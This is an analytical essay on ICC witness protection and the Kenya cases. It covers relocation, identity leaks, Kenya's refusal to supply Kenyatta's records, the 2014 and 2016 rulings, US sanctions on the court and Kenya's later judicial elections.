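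Witnesses do not always get the protection they want. In October 2015 the prosecution called a witness known as P039 against Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia leader. The judges gave him a pseudonym but refused to distort his face and voice in broadcasts, so he declined to testify, according to *Recorded Testimony of Witness Who Declined to Testify at Ntaganda Trial*, an article on International Justice Monitor, a website that follows international trials. The prosecution asked the judges to reconsider, to compel him to testify or to add further protection. They refused each request, though they later provisionally admitted his earlier statements. The prosecution therefore lost the live testimony of a witness it had been in contact with since 2005.

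Closed hearings hide much more. On the day International Justice Monitor reported on P039, another Ntaganda witness gave all her evidence in closed session, and the day before, lawyers had cross-examined a third witness entirely in private. But nobody outside the room can judge whether a witness heard this way was convincing. This was a particular problem in the Kenyan trial because Ruto's supporters were already telling people that the witnesses were paid liars, and the prosecution could not reply by pointing to evidence the judges had heard in private.

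Face and voice distortion and closed sessions don't hide a person's identity from people who already know the witness has gone to The Hague. P-0536 testified behind a curtain and under a pseudonym, but people online were guessing at her name within hours.

### Emergencies and short moves

The court has an Initial Response System for witnesses in immediate danger. A witness can call a hotline at any hour, and local partners will take them to a safe place nearby. Protection officers from the Victims and Witnesses Unit then assess the threat and decide whether the witness needs further protection. The partners are paid and have some background in security, but they do not know in advance who might call. Eikel described the system as working only in defined areas where several witnesses live.

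Whether the system works depends on who the local partners are. In Uganda the national police helped to run it, which was reasonable because the court was pursuing a rebel group, the Lord's Resistance Army. In Kenya, where the original suspects included a former police chief, a witness might well prefer to take his chances alone than let the police drive him away.

The court has also tried measures short of full relocation, such as safe houses and extra patrols. In the Central African Republic it helped to set up a "neighbourhood watch" of civilian guards in areas with many witnesses. It also developed an "assisted move", in which a witness who has not yet faced a life-threatening incident goes to another country with his family and receives temporary support until he can provide for himself. These measures disrupt witnesses' lives less than full relocation does, but they rely on physical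 distance from those making threats, and the witnesses in Gicheru's case could be reached by telephone.

### Relocation abroad

The court's protection programme is its last resort. It moves a witness and close relations away from the source of the threat, sometimes permanently. Either the prosecution or the defence can apply on a witness's behalf. The Victims and Witnesses Unit then interviews the witness and family members and makes its own assessment, which in 2008 took at least two or three months on average. At that time the unit had 38 permanent staff for all of the court's investigations, 13 of whom did psychosocial work.

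The unit also set a high bar for admission to its protection programme. In October 2007 the prosecution told the judges in the Lubanga case that 35 of its 37 trial witnesses needed the unit's protection. It had referred 11 of them in good time and the other 24 much too late, in the judges' view. The prosecution wanted the programme to eliminate "all foreseeable risks", but the unit would admit only people who were highly likely to be harmed or killed unless somebody acted. The judges sided with the unit, and the trial was delayed because the prosecution could not safely disclose the names of the witnesses the unit had turned down.

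The unit's caution is understandable, since relocation uproots a whole family and places are scarce. But a test based on the likelihood of physical harm will not identify witnesses who are likely to be offered bribes. The full criteria are confidential, so the unit may also consider bribery.

Even an accepted witness needs a country to go to. States have to cooperate with the court in many other ways, but they don't have to take in its witnesses. By November 2009 the court had sent 210 diplomatic notes asking for relocation agreements and received 31 replies. Of about 110 member states, ten signed a general framework agreement and two others agreed to help in particular cases. In May 2010 the court's rate of successful relocations was still no higher than 40 per cent, according to figures Eikel collected.

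The Registry hoped that states would give money more readily than they would take in witnesses, so from 2009 it developed a special fund through which one state could pay for a witness to live in another. At a court seminar in 2010, a Belgian representative objected that a host state with no financial stake might do little to integrate the witnesses. The objection has some force, but poorer African states could hardly have hosted witnesses at their own expense, and a witness from Eldoret would probably find it easier to settle in one of them than in northern Europe.

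The court's early record of keeping witnesses physically safe was good. Eikel wrote that none of the more than 500 witnesses up to then seemed to have suffered serious harm because of their dealings with the court. The Kenyan cases spoiled that record when the prosecution later reported that one of its vital witnesses was presumed dead. They also showed that the court could lose the testimony of a witness who was physically safe.

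### Who may move a witness

The prosecution's investigators usually know a witness best and are often the first to hear of a threat. In the Katanga case, the prosecution tried to act on that knowledge by moving, on its own initiative, four of the witnesses whom the Registrar had refused to admit to the protection programme. It called this "preventive relocation" and relied on its duty under Article 68(1).

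In April 2008 a pre-trial judge ordered the prosecution to stop relocating witnesses on its own, and accused it of misusing its mandate to take over a decision that belonged to the Registry. She also excluded the statements of two of the relocated witnesses. Without those statements, the prosecutor withdrew a charge of sexual slavery, though the charge later returned to the case. The Registry then admitted the two witnesses to the protection programme after all, because it thought the prosecution's unauthorised move had created new risks. Its view of the original risk had not changed.

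On 26 November 2008, a majority of the appeals judges held in the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2008) that the Victims and Witnesses Unit is responsible for all witness relocations, including those outside the formal programme. The prosecutor keeps a more general mandate to protect witnesses, and if the prosecutor and the unit disagree, the judges decide.

Two judges, Georghis Pikis and Daniel Nsereko, dissented. They considered Article 68 the main provision on protection and thought the unit's job was to carry out measures that the prosecutor found necessary. Their argument from the drafting history had some merit, since the majority had examined the origins of only one of the conflicting articles. The majority's rule still seems better. If prosecutors could relocate the people whose evidence they need to another country, defence lawyers would call it a bribe, and the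 suspicion would sometimes be reasonable.

This causes delay and means that a second department has to be convinced. Relations between the two offices did improve. In March 2011, the month the judges summoned the six Kenyan suspects, the prosecutor and the Registrar signed a joint protocol on protection, which they have not published. The Kenya cases were thus among the first in which the two offices had agreed on rules from the start of the proceedings against the suspects, so confusion between departments is probably not the main reason the witnesses were lost.

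### Where a name can leak

A witness who attended one of the alleged planning meetings and still lives near Eldoret could be identified at almost every step from first contact to testimony.

1. **Introduction.** Somebody he trusts puts him in touch with investigators. That person now knows, and will still know if they fall out with the prosecution or need money.
2. **Interview.** He has to leave home for a day or more and explain why. Investigators follow "good practices" for concealing such contacts, most of which the court keeps secret. The prosecution itself has acknowledged that these practices help to avoid creating risks but do little about risks that already exist.
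3. **Assessment.** The prosecution writes up his history, any threats so far and the protection he already has. If it refers him to the programme, staff of the Victims and Witnesses Unit ask him many of the same questions again and interview his family, so now his family knows too.
4. **Confirmation of charges.** The defence receives a redacted statement or a summary. If the meeting happened as he says, the accused was there, and may be able to work out who is talking.
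5. **Full disclosure.** The defence gets the name and sends people to check his story. They are entitled to do so, but a few questions in a small town about one man's whereabouts in December 2007 can tell the neighbours plenty.
6. **Relocation.** If he moves, people notice the empty house. He will also want to ring home, and he may stay in touch with other witnesses.
7. **Testimony.** He speaks behind a curtain under a pseudonym. One unguarded detail about his job or his village in open session may be enough for people who know him.

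A judge can punish a lawyer who reveals a witness's name after disclosure, or close the hearing to the public when the witness testifies. The court has much less control over what happens before disclosure and over telephone calls. Even where it can act, the threat of punishment only helps if the court can find out who revealed the name and have that person arrested.

### Relatives, allowances and the charge of inducement

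The protection programme covers close relations as well as the witness, and Article 43(6) covers others at risk because of someone's testimony. The court still has to limit which relatives it includes, because each household needs a state willing to take it, and the more relatives the court includes, the fewer witnesses it can place. Relatives who are left out remain exposed to pressure, and they can pass on an offer to a witness whose address nobody else knows.

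Relocated witnesses also tend to depend on the court for money, at least at first, because they have left behind farms and businesses and may not speak the local language or have permission to work. They can spend years living on a modest allowance before they appear in court, which makes them easier targets for someone offering a bribe of 5 million shillings.

The same allowances were the basis for the defence side's claim that witnesses had invented their stories for money and a home abroad. P-0495's version of this claim was not credible, but the general concern is legitimate, because relocation to a safer and richer country can be worth far more to a poor person than a cash bribe.

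Witnesses for both sides have seen testifying as an opportunity to stay abroad. Three Congolese prisoners whom the defence had called to The Hague asked for asylum in the Netherlands. The judges found that the men could return safely to Congo. International Justice Monitor (2011) reported that the judges held that the court's duty to detain the men had in principle ended, and told the Registry to consult the Netherlands and Congo about who should hold them next.

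The court answers the charge of inducement mainly by pointing out that the prosecution can ask for protection but cannot grant it. The decision belongs to Registry staff, who also serve the defence and have no stake in a conviction. This is a good answer to the claim that prosecutors bought testimony, but a weaker one to the concern that witnesses exaggerate on their own account. A witness normally tells his story before the staff decide whether to protect him, and he may guess that a more dramatic story will help. At the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, one of the criteria for admission to protection was that the person had relevant and essential evidence. If the ICC applies a similar criterion, witnesses have an incentive to exaggerate.

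The Kenya cases count against the strongest version of the defence argument, that the prospect of a comfortable life abroad was enough to make witnesses lie for the prosecution. If it had been, it should also have been enough to keep them loyal, but several gave up the court's support for promised payments, most of which never arrived in full. This suggests that life under protection was less attractive than critics claimed, though it does not prove that the witnesses' first statements were true.

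### Kenya's Witness Protection Agency

Because relocation is so disruptive, the court and its supporters would rather see witnesses protected in their own countries. Human Rights Watch (2022) told the Assembly of States Parties that relocation should be a last resort and that states should help one another build national protection programmes, especially in countries where the ICC is investigating. Kenya's laws made it look like a promising place for this. Its parliament passed a Witness Protection Act in 2006, which put protection under the attorney general, and amended it in 2010 to create a separate Witness Protection Agency.

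For ordinary criminal cases, Kenya's witness protection agency was a clear improvement on the conditions the Waki commissioners had worked under. But ICC witnesses had reasons to avoid it. It was a state body, funded from the state budget while Kenyatta was finance minister, and from April 2013 he and Ruto led the government. Any such agency also relies on the police for guards and information about threats, and Kenya's police had killed people during the violence.

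None of this is evidence that anyone in the agency betrayed a witness, and its staff may all have been honest. But a witness has to decide whom to trust before there is any evidence, and he is the one who suffers if he is wrong. To register, he would have to tell state officials that he was testifying against the country's leaders, which was the fact he most needed to hide.

The Rome Statute requires a witness's home state to help the court protect him on its territory, but it lets every other state refuse to take him in. This made it harder to protect witnesses in the Kenya cases, because they feared their own government and could move abroad only if a government they might have trusted agreed to accept them.

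### The protection programme today

The Victims and Witnesses Unit, now the Victims and Witnesses Section, was directly or indirectly responsible for about 700 people at the end of 2024, according to the ICC's *Report on activities and programme performance of the International Criminal Court* (2025). That total includes dependants and other people at risk, so the number of witnesses is smaller. The section is trying to reduce the risks to these people so that they can return to normal life and leave the programme, which also frees places.

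Witnesses now routinely testify by video link. Of the 72 who appeared in trials in 2024, 36 did so. This spares them a conspicuous journey to the Netherlands, though somebody still has to organise a secure room near where they live. Staff assessed every witness for protection and psychological needs and recommended special measures 39 times.

The shortage of host countries has continued since the Kenya cases ended. When the Czech Republic signed a relocation agreement in December 2022, the ICC's Registrar thanked the Czechs for their voluntary cooperation and hoped other states would move "from words to deeds" (ICC, 2022). In 2024 the Registry had a task force looking for more partner states, and used European Union money for witness protection training in East Africa and south-eastern Europe. The Coalition for the ICC's *Is enough being done to protect ICC witnesses?* also called for more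 agreements.

### American sanctions

US sanctions are the newest threat to the programme. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on people connected with the court, chiefly because of its investigations concerning Israel and American forces. By October 2026 the United States had sanctioned 13 court officials, ten of them judges, according to Human Rights First (2026), an American advocacy group. On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself. American people and companies may no longer deal with the ICC without a licence or exemption, and the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, spoke openly of "crippling its ability to operate", according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026).

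The Treasury issued four licences the same day. One permits the transactions needed to keep the court running for 180 days, until early April 2027. The State Department said this period was meant to give member states time to address American objections, while Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions against the ICC*, described it as an ultimatum. Judging by their titles, listed in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), a post on a sanctions law blog, the other licences cover telecommunications and business software, pensions, and detainees. None of the titles mentions witnesses, so payments for their protection presumably fall under the general 180-day licence rather than a separate one like the detainees'.

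So far, the documented harm from sanctions has fallen more on organisations around the court than on protected witnesses. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported severe effects on human rights groups, some of which the United States had sanctioned directly. In the Coalition for the ICC's *Reject ICC-related Sanctions*, an Afghan human rights organisation said sanctions had made it harder to document atrocities under the Taliban. FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, warned in *ASP24* of "over-compliance", where banks and suppliers refuse even lawful business as a precaution. It asked states to secure stable payment channels.

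These groups often introduce witnesses to investigators and are often the first to notice when one is in trouble. The protection programme itself is also at risk, though nobody has yet documented a case. A relocated family needs money for rent, school fees and medical care in a country where it may know nobody, and the Registry has to send that money through banks that do business in dollars. If a bank stops a transfer, the family may have to turn to somebody else for help, and the Kenyan witnesses found that others were ready to offer it.

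The European Union could reduce the effect of the sanctions with its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urged the European Commission to activate the statute for the court before the 180-day licence runs out. This would most help the court's banks and suppliers in Europe. A bank in an African host country could still decide that a small account connected with the ICC was not worth the risk.

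## The Kenyatta case: lost witnesses and withheld records

The case against Kenyatta never reached trial. The prosecution had relied on a few men who said they were present when Kenyatta and his allies planned the attacks. After those men withdrew or disowned their accounts, prosecutors tried to replace their evidence with Kenyatta's bank, telephone and company records, which were in Kenya, where he was by then president.

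### Witness 4 and the charges against Muthaura

The first important loss was Witness 4, who was due to testify that Francis Muthaura, the head of the civil service and Kenyatta's co-accused, had attended a meeting to plan the Mungiki attacks. Instead he admitted lying and taking bribes, according to *Francis Muthaura*, a BBC report carried by the Ghanaian newspaper Graphic. On 11 March 2013, a week after Kenya's election, Bensouda told the judges she was withdrawing the charges against Muthaura. The judges ruled on her request a week later in the ICC's *Decision on the withdrawal of charges against Mr Muthaura* (2013).

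Bensouda gave other reasons for the withdrawal in a statement from the ICC prosecutor's office. Several people who might have known what Muthaura did had died, and others were too afraid to testify. The Kenyan government had also failed to hand over important evidence or help her office reach critical witnesses.

Witness 4 recanted before Kenyatta took office in April 2013, so Kenyatta's presidency can't explain the loss of this witness. Somebody had paid the witness, but nobody has publicly established who.

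### The witnesses lost in 2013

Kenyatta's trial was due to open on 5 February 2014. In December 2013, Bensouda announced that she had lost two key witnesses, Witnesses 11 and 12. One had told prosecutors in the last months of the year that he was no longer willing to testify, and the other had confessed on 4 December to giving false evidence. Bensouda admitted that she could not prove the charges beyond reasonable doubt without them. She asked for three more months to follow up two remaining leads, but both had failed by the end of January.

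Human Rights Watch (2014) reported the prosecution's explanation for the other losses. Three trial witnesses and several people who had agreed to help at the pre-trial stage had withdrawn because they feared for their safety. Unidentified people had tried to persuade three more witnesses to recant or withdraw, in some cases with bribes. The prosecution accepted that it had no evidence of direct intimidation, but attributed some of the withdrawals at least partly to hostility to the court in parts of Kenya.

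The prosecution also alleged that members of the Mungiki had disappeared or been killed. In 2009 Philip Alston, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, had reported that Kenya's police were killing many Mungiki members, so some may have died for reasons unconnected with the court. Either way, a surviving member thinking of testifying would have been frightened, because he would have been giving evidence against the man in charge of those police.

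Much less is publicly known about interference in this case than about the alleged bribery network in the Ruto and Sang case. The court has published tampering warrants for three people, all suspected of approaching witnesses against Ruto and Sang. In *How to beat the ICC* (ISS Today, 2014), Allison thought the deaths, disappearances and changed stories pointed to a sustained campaign that helped Kenyatta, but knew of no evidence that Kenyatta had personally taken part.

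### The defence's account

Kenyatta's lawyers argued instead that the witnesses had lied from the start. His lead counsel, Steven Kay, called the statements of Witnesses 4 and 12 "lies" at a hearing on 5 February 2014, the day the trial should have opened (transcript, ICC, *Status Conference*, 2014). He argued that the two accounts were central to the allegation of a common plan, and that the pre-trial judges had therefore sent Kenyatta to trial on false evidence.

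Kay also blamed the confirmation hearing, where the prosecution did not have to call its witnesses. The defence wanted to call ten witnesses, but the judges allowed it two. It submitted written denials from people who had supposedly been at the meetings, and pointed out where the prosecution's witnesses had contradicted themselves or changed their stories. According to Kay, the judge rejected all of this and considered only the prosecution's side.

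His account is supported by Witness 12's confession and by the prosecution's decision to stop relying on Witnesses 4 and 12. Witness 4's bribes cast some doubt on that account, but they don't prove that his original story was true, because someone might also bribe a false witness whose testimony could help convict them. Bensouda later referred carefully to witnesses who "subsequently alleged that they had lied" about being at crucial meetings, and she did not concede that the meetings never happened. Because there was no trial, no court ever questioned the men to find out which version was false.

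Each side also accused the other of mistreating witnesses. In December 2013 the trial judges found that the defence had shown "serious disregard" for the safety of its own witnesses. By the end of 2014 a prosecution witness was under investigation after the defence complained of interference with people it hoped to call as witnesses.

A stronger investigation would have survived the loss of two or three witnesses. Fergal Gaynor, the lawyer for the victims, thought that Kenya's obstruction was partly why the prosecution depended so heavily on them. A Kenyan court had issued a temporary order that stopped prosecutors from interviewing ten senior police officers. The order was still in force three years later, and Gaynor told the judges that Kenya's attorney general had never challenged it. Lawyers for Muthaura and Ali, meanwhile, had submitted 39 written statements from police and other law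 enforcement officials.

This is good evidence that the prosecution and the defence did not have equal access to the police. It is a weaker explanation for why prosecutors relied so heavily on Witnesses 4 and 12 for evidence of the meetings themselves, since the ten officers may have known nothing about those meetings.

### What documents could have added

Prosecutors alleged that Kenyatta had personally provided large sums of money, which intermediaries passed down in cash to the attackers. If so, someone had probably withdrawn or transferred the money around January 2008. Ben Gumpert, who led for the prosecution at the February hearing, argued that large unexplained movements of money in the records would support the charges, while the absence of such movements would suggest that Kenyatta was innocent, or at least had not paid for the violence in the way prosecutors believed.

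Telephone records could have tested the other half of the case by showing who rang whom, when and for how long. Organising attacks in several towns within a few days requires communication, and Kenyans were already using mobile phones heavily in 2008. Gaynor compared Kenya with Lebanon, where the UN team investigating the 2005 murder of the former prime minister Rafik Hariri had collected more than 5 billion records of calls and texts within two years. He said prosecutors in the Kenyan case had been misled about what data existed, obstructed when they tried to get it, and given some records that were fabricated.

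Documents were not vulnerable to intimidation or bribery as witnesses were, but they would still have left gaps. A bank statement can show that someone withdrew a large amount of cash but not what he spent it on, and a call record doesn't show what the callers discussed. A wealthy man with many businesses also has many innocent reasons to move money. To prove that a suspicious withdrawal was connected to murder, the prosecution would probably still have needed a witness who had seen the cash change hands or knew what it was for.

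Judge Kuniko Ozaki, who presided, pressed Gumpert on whether financial records could sustain the charges without Witnesses 11 and 12. He did not rule it out, but called the idea "just the wildest speculation", since he had not seen the records. He also conceded that the evidence had fallen short because of what had happened to the witnesses, and that this "was not a question of non-cooperation". Both admissions hurt him later, when the judges had to decide how long Kenyatta should wait.

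### The request of 8 April 2014

The prosecution first asked for financial and other records in April 2012, two years after the investigation opened and three months after the judges confirmed the charges. It then exchanged letters with the government for more than a year and a half. It did not ask the judges to find Kenya in breach of its duty to cooperate until 29 November 2013, when it was already losing witnesses.

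Kenya's government maintained that such requests had to come from the judges, because the relevant article of the Rome Statute refers to requests by "the Court". Kay thought this reading was reasonable. Gumpert replied that Kenya had answered some of the prosecutor's other requests without raising the objection, and had told the Assembly of States Parties in November 2013 that it was complying with all of them. On 31 March 2014 the judges confirmed that the prosecutor could make the requests herself, and criticised Kenya for a "substantial unexplained delay". But they postponed any formal finding and moved the trial to 7 October to give Kenya a limited further opportunity to produce the records (Koh, 2014, *ICC Trial Chamber Adjourns Commencement Date of Kenyatta Trial*).

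The prosecution sent a revised request on 8 April. It covered eight kinds of record, most of them for the period from June 2007 to mid-December 2010. It extended to any company, partnership or trust in which Kenyatta had an interest, since a businessman need not pay for things from his personal account. The results appear in the ICC's *Decision on Prosecution's application for a finding of non-compliance under Article 87(7)* (2014):

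| Records | What Kenya supplied | Its reason for not supplying the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and trusts | Nothing | The registry needs a company's name or number to search |
| Land transfers | Nothing | A search requires the land reference number, the title certificate and other papers |
| Tax | Confirmation that he was not registered for VAT, and summaries of his income tax | The tax authority does not keep the returns themselves |
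| Vehicles | Records of his own vehicles | It cannot identify vehicles used by entities linked to a person |
| Bank accounts | Three or four months of statements out of more than three years | No adequate reason |
| Foreign exchange | Confirmation that no transactions above $10,000 appeared in his name | It did not search for linked companies |
| Telephone and mobile money | Nothing | Phone companies did not have to register users then; a court order is necessary |
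| Intelligence | Confirmation that none existed | Not applicable: the service had not targeted him |

Two of the more useful answers came from Kenyatta rather than the government. His lawyers agreed to the release of three months of bank statements and volunteered the registration numbers of his vehicles. They later stopped helping, complaining that they had received too little credit and that a defendant should not have to prove his innocence. Kenyatta was entitled to take that position, but Kenya could not rely on it because the judges had already ruled that a state's duty to cooperate does not depend on the consent of the accused.

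### Kenya's reasons

The attorney general, Githu Muigai, argued that the government's job was to help obtain evidence the prosecution had identified, and that prosecutors were asking it to investigate for them. He said that if they supplied telephone numbers, land references or vehicle registrations, Kenya could produce the matching records within 72 hours. He added that there would have been no difficulty if the prosecution had asked five years earlier instead of on the eve of trial.

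The point about timing was fair. The rest was less convincing, since the prosecution had asked for the numbers because it did not have them. Kenyatta was a cabinet minister during the period in question, and prosecutors asked whether the government kept a list of contact numbers for ministers and members of parliament. They never got an answer.

The judges examined each of the government's explanations. Muigai had said that a search of the land records required a taxpayer's personal identification number and that he had no way of knowing Kenyatta's. The judges took a quick look at the ministry's public form, which suggested that the number might be that of the person making the search. Even if the form required Kenyatta's number, they found it unreasonable to claim that the government could not find it. Prosecutors had also suggested looking for payments of stamp duty on land sales. The government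 sent that suggestion back to the land ministry, although it could have asked the tax authorities.

Company records mattered most, because investigators could have used them to learn whose accounts, vehicles and land to look for next. Kenya said that it could not search about 2 million company files by a person's name. The judges noticed that companies had to declare their directors' other directorships, so the file of one company connected with Kenyatta might have led to several more. Tax returns or office holders' declarations of interests offered another way to find such companies. The judges did not understand why neither the government nor the prosecution had tried tracing the directorships, and found no adequate explanation for the government's failure to try the tax returns or declarations.

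The government's excuse was weakest for the bank records. On 29 July 2014 the judges upheld the request for the full period, but Kenya took no further steps to get the statements. It also did not arrange the meetings with bank officials that prosecutors wanted. Muigai described the earlier agreement to hold them by 8 August as "in principle".

The judges held that Kenya's conduct over tax, bank and telephone records fell below the standard of good faith that the court expects of its members. Muigai had damaged the government's position at a hearing in February 2014, when he said that he would comply if there were "a proper defendant" before the court and enough evidence against that defendant. Those questions were not for the government to decide, especially since the defendant led it.

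None of this proves that the missing records would have incriminated Kenyatta. Officials may have stalled to protect him, or because no civil servant wanted to be the one who handed over the president's bank statements, which Allison thought would have taken exceptional courage. Some records may also have been gone by 2014.

### The decisions of 3 December 2014

By September 2014 the prosecution considered its talks with Kenya deadlocked. It asked the judges to postpone the trial until Kenya complied, however long that took, while the defence asked them to end the case. Kenyatta attended the October hearing on both requests.

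The judges answered on 3 December in two decisions, which the ICC's *Kenyatta case* (2014) summarises. In the first, they refused to postpone the trial any further. The prosecution admitted that its evidence was too weak for a conviction and that even complete records might not be enough. Kenyatta, who was presumed innocent, had a right to a trial without undue delay. The victims had a legitimate interest in seeing those responsible held to account, but the judges did not think an open-ended delay would serve that interest. They gave Bensouda one week to withdraw the charges or show that her evidence had improved.

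The judges also refused the defence's request to terminate the case, and said that Bensouda could bring new charges later if she found enough evidence. *Kenyatta trial on its last legs* (2014) quotes their complaint that both sides had relied on the situation being exceptional instead of finding a clear legal basis for their requests. A legal commentary published the same day, *The end of the Kenyatta trial?* (2014), welcomed the result as a return to the rights of the accused after a period in which prosecutors had invoked vague ideas such as "ending impunity" to limit those rights.

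That seems right on the law, since an accused person should not spend years under charges that the prosecutor admits she cannot prove. But Kenyatta led the government responsible for much of the delay, so the rule that protects defendants from slow prosecutors also rewarded his government for holding up the case.

The second decision concerned Kenya's conduct. Article 87(7) of the Rome Statute allows a non-compliance finding only if a state's failure to cooperate has prevented the court from doing its work. Until then, the court had made such findings against states including Chad and Malawi for failing to arrest Omar al-Bashir, the president of Sudan, but it had never ruled on a state's refusal to produce evidence. That is harder to judge than a failure to arrest, because a state can comply in part, handing over some documents and offering excuses for the rest.

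The judges found that Kenya had taken no meaningful steps to compel anyone to produce the records, and that this failure had compromised the investigation and the court's ability to establish the truth. They still refused to make a formal finding of non-compliance or refer Kenya to the Assembly of States Parties.

The judges' main reason was the prosecution's performance. It had been slow to follow up its original request and should have brought the dispute to them much earlier. It repeatedly told the judges that it was in no position to challenge Kenya's explanations, when a search of public websites would have given it material to do so. The judges said they would have expected more "diligence, persistence and, where necessary, flexibility" from an office that really wanted the documents. They also doubted that a referral could help a trial that was about to end, and did not think it should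 make up for a poor investigation.

Both criticisms were justified, but they concern different failures. A faster prosecution would have exposed Kenya's resistance sooner, perhaps while Witnesses 11 and 12 were still available, but it could not have forced a bank in Nairobi to open its files. The judges let the prosecution's mistakes count in Kenya's favour, which gave other governments reason to hope that their own obstruction might also go unpunished if the prosecutor was careless.

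### The withdrawal

Bensouda withdrew the charges on 5 December. In *Statement of the Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Fatou Bensouda* (2014), she called it "a dark day for international criminal justice" and gave three causes. People who might have had important evidence had died or were too terrified to testify. Key witnesses had withdrawn or changed their accounts. Kenya had not provided most of the records she had asked for. She stressed that Kenyatta had not been acquitted and that she could reopen the case if new evidence appeared.

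Justice Info's *Bensouda slams lack of Kenyan cooperation as Kenyatta says he is "vindicated"* (2014) reported that Kenyatta said he felt "vindicated" and that his conscience was clear. He complained that the prosecution had rushed the case to court "without proper investigation" and that the ICC had failed the victims as well as him. His supporters celebrated in the streets of Nairobi.

Some of the court's supporters partly agreed with him about the investigation. Human Rights Watch thought that the prosecutor's office habitually investigated too little, which may have hampered this case, and independent experts later criticised the office's work on Kenya too. REDRESS criticised the court's "timidity" towards an uncooperative government and said it should have followed up the allegations of intimidation as early as possible. At that point 725 victims were taking part in the case, which ended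 before any evidence was heard at trial. Gaynor had met 585 people during 2013, most of whom wanted the trial to go ahead.

The judges formally closed the proceedings on 13 March 2015. They kept the court's power to prosecute anyone who had interfered with witnesses or evidence, and left the witnesses' protective measures in place.

### From the appeal to the Assembly

Within a week, Bensouda asked for permission to appeal the decision to let Kenya off, and the trial judges granted it, The Standard reported. In August 2015 the appeals judges reversed that decision, the court announced in *ICC Appeals Chamber reverses decision* (2015). They held that the trial judges had confused Kenya's compliance with the separate question of what should happen to Kenyatta's case. They also found that the trial judges had failed to settle whether the court itself could do more to get the records, and had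 assessed the prosecution's conduct inconsistently. The appeals judges sent the matter back for a new decision.

On 19 September 2016 the trial judges formally found that Kenya had failed to comply and referred the matter to the Assembly. This was more than four years after the first request for records and 21 months after Bensouda withdrew the charges. The trial of Ruto and Sang had ended that April, so there was no longer any trial over the violence in which the missing records could help.

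The Rome Statute does not specify what the Assembly should do with a referral. The Assembly's executive committee, the Bureau, had said in 2011 that the Assembly could make "political and diplomatic efforts". The Assembly can't fine a member or order a search. A state loses its vote under the treaty if it falls far enough behind on its financial contributions, but there is no similar rule for a state that withholds evidence. Kenya also sat in the Assembly, among governments that might one day face requests for their own leaders' records.

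As far as the public record shows, the Assembly imposed no penalty on Kenya, and Kenya never handed over the missing records. The finding produced no evidence, but it remains a formal ruling that Kenya broke its treaty obligations, which has some value for lawyers in later disputes.

### What defiance cost Kenya

The charges themselves did hurt Kenya diplomatically for a while. Barack Obama left Kenya off his African tour in 2013, and American officials mentioned the ICC cases when they explained why. He visited in July 2015, after the charges against Kenyatta had been withdrawn but while the dispute over the records was still before the appeals judges. The harm therefore seems to have come from having an accused president, and the case had to end for it to stop.

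There is little sign that the 2016 finding hurt Kenya later. On 1 December 2026 the Assembly elected Njoki Ndung'u, a judge of Kenya's Supreme Court, to the ICC. According to *Kenya's Justice Njoki Ndung'u elected to the International Criminal Court* (Thome, 2026), she won the last of six open seats with 82 votes in the fourth round and will serve nine years from March 2027. Ruto, now Kenya's president, had launched her candidacy in May and promised to lobby other member states for her.

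Kenya's deputy president, Kithure Kindiki, called Njoki Ndung'u's election as an ICC judge a major endorsement of the country's legal expertise (allAfrica, *Kindiki Welcomes Njoki Ndung'u's Election As ICC Judge, Hails Kenya's Legal Standing*, 2026). In November, UN members had elected Kenya's Phoebe Okowa to a nine-year term at the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states (Tongola, *Kenya's Phoebe Okowa elected ICJ Judge for nine-year term*).

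Neither vote is good evidence that governments had forgiven Kenya, because they vote by secret ballot, often trade support across several elections, and choose between individuals. Ndung'u had no part in withholding Kenyatta's bank statements, and rejecting a qualified judge because of what her government did would have been unfair. She needed four rounds, which may mean that some states had doubts about Kenya, or only that the race was crowded. Kenya's defeats in other elections are also weak evidence of how governments viewed its conduct. Omelo, in *ICC gamble*, counted Ndung'u's candidacy as Kenya's third attempt at a top international post in less than a decade. Kenya had lost elections to lead the African Union's commission in 2017 and 2025, but the voters were African governments, many of which had taken its side against the court.

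The election shows that a non-compliance finding did not stop Kenya from getting a judge elected to the court it had defied, even though the same Assembly had received the finding ten years earlier. Any deterrent effect must therefore come from embarrassment, and Kenya has shown few signs of that. Its parliament voted in 2013 to leave the Rome Statute, but Kenya never left. If it had, it would have lost its vote and its platform in the Assembly.

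Kenya used its platform at the Assembly again this year. Tongola's *Amnesty accuses Kenya of undermining ICC accountability despite Njoki Ndung'u's election* reports that critics of the Kenyan delegation's speech accused Kenya of seeking rule changes that would shield powerful leaders, and the nationals of superpowers, from prosecution. Kenya also campaigned for protection for serving leaders in 2013, when its own president was facing trial. The court is now under American sanctions, so the new proposals may find more support than Kenya could have gathered alone.

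## Compelling witnesses and relying on their earlier statements

When the Kenyatta prosecution ran short of witnesses, it turned to bank and telephone records. In the trial of Ruto and Sang, prosecutors tried to recover the lost testimony by asking the judges to order reluctant witnesses to appear. When several of those witnesses appeared and disowned what they had told investigators, prosecutors asked the judges to rely on the earlier statements instead. The trial judges largely agreed to both requests. The appeals judges upheld the summonses but ruled that the statements could not be used as evidence of what had happened.

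### Ordering witnesses to appear

On 17 April 2014, two of the three trial judges ordered eight unwilling prosecution witnesses to testify, by video link or at a place in Kenya, and asked Kenya's government to help ensure they appeared. Judge Olga Herrera Carbuccia dissented. Marschner (2016) lists P-0397, P-0495 and P-0516 among the eight in *Recent Jurisprudential Developments at the ICC on Retroactivity*, a trial-monitoring report from Stanford University.

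The Rome Statute is unclear on whether the court can force anyone to testify. Article 64(6)(b) lets trial judges "require the attendance and testimony of witnesses", with the help of states if necessary. But Article 93, which lists the kinds of help states must give the court, includes "facilitating the voluntary appearance" of witnesses. The defence took this to mean that nobody has to testify at the ICC against their will.

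The majority relied partly on implied powers, the doctrine that an international body has the powers it needs to do its job even if its founding treaty does not list them. On this view, states cannot have meant to create a criminal court that any witness could ignore. The majority also held that Kenya's duty to cooperate extended to summonses, because Article 93 covers serving court documents and any other assistance that a state's own law does not forbid, and Kenya's own courts routinely summon witnesses.

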